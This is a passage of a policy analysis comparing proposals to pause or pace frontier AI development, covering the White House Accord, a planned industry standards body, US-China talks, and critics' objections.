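| Trigger | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | A new frontier model, or one that reaches a set threshold | A model reaches an agreed level, measured partly by perplexity |
| Required response | The developer and its rivals pause related work until precautions are in place | Assess risks, wait before using the model to build a successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further, starting with monitorability |
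| Who decides | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version | Government, with an agency able to extend the wait | Not stated |
| Verification | Developers' own tests or a shared auditor's | Independent testing and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| Penalty | From public criticism to legal sanctions, depending on the version | Government could block the model | Not stated |
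| Foreign developers | Bound only if they join or the law reaches them | Seek coordination with China while keeping export controls | Every frontier lab should commit, but with no stated means of binding them |

Amodei's plan is the most complete, mainly because it gives a government the power to say no. OpenAI's is the only one with a common scale for measuring models. An agency could combine the two by using perplexity to flag models for closer testing. The score's failure to detect some dangers would then matter less, provided the agency also tested unflagged models.

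### What exists so far

Three efforts at coordination were under way by autumn, and none of them required anyone to stop at a threshold.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the Accord emphasises self-regulation through four layers of oversight, including internal controls and an outside auditor, and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants to use the Accord as a starting point. He says the signatory companies agreed to develop standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could help.

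The second effort is a standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body in July and compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

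Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch a safety body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made in public, and might test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some in the industry doubt that the existing federal testing centre has enough expertise or money to examine the most complex models.

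The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which a federal regulator supervises. Without a similar law, developers could refuse to join a body that three companies had set up by themselves, or leave when a rule became expensive. Benchmarks for existing commitments would also not restore a pause that Anthropic no longer promises. If the body told its members to stop training, it would need legal protection against antitrust claims.

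In the third effort, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that they also planned a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could help with the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but neither country has to pause when the other reports an incident.

### The case against binding limits

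President Trump is the main obstacle to an American law. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that he has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and the Associated Press quoted him in September as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Democrats won control of Congress in November and may press for safety rules, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding his veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

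Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. Meta signed the Accord, which is compatible with his view because it leaves enforcement to the companies. His approach works best when a faulty product mainly hurts the company's own customers, who can sue or switch to a competitor. It works less well for a pandemic started with a model's help, which would also kill people who had never used the model and cost far more than any company could pay.

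Another objection is that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only well-funded labs can afford would shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A threshold high enough to catch only frontier models would spare most start-ups, but it would still burden the few small teams that reach the frontier, such as the teams of fewer than thirty people that Painter described.

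Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Unchecked officials are a real danger, but the government already has some of this power and used it in June to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. A law with published thresholds and a right of appeal could leave officials less discretion than they have now.

Other critics think pacing does far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Someone who believes no safeguard could control such a system has no reason to want a threshold that a company can pass with a good enough argument. Amodei replies that safe AI is possible and that its benefits are great, in addition to his worry about authoritarian states.

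### Google's releases

Google supports common standards but kept releasing models while its rivals held some back. Hassabis said Amodei's September essay "points towards the right path forward". Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

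A company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and decline to follow it alone, which is roughly Anthropic's position on its own strictest recommendations. The releases also don't show that Google was careless, since its safeguards may have been adequate. Anthropic itself released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was halting general releases, but companies that wanted a newer model could still buy one from Google. The number that did so would be some of the best evidence yet on how much work customers move to competitors when a developer withholds a model.
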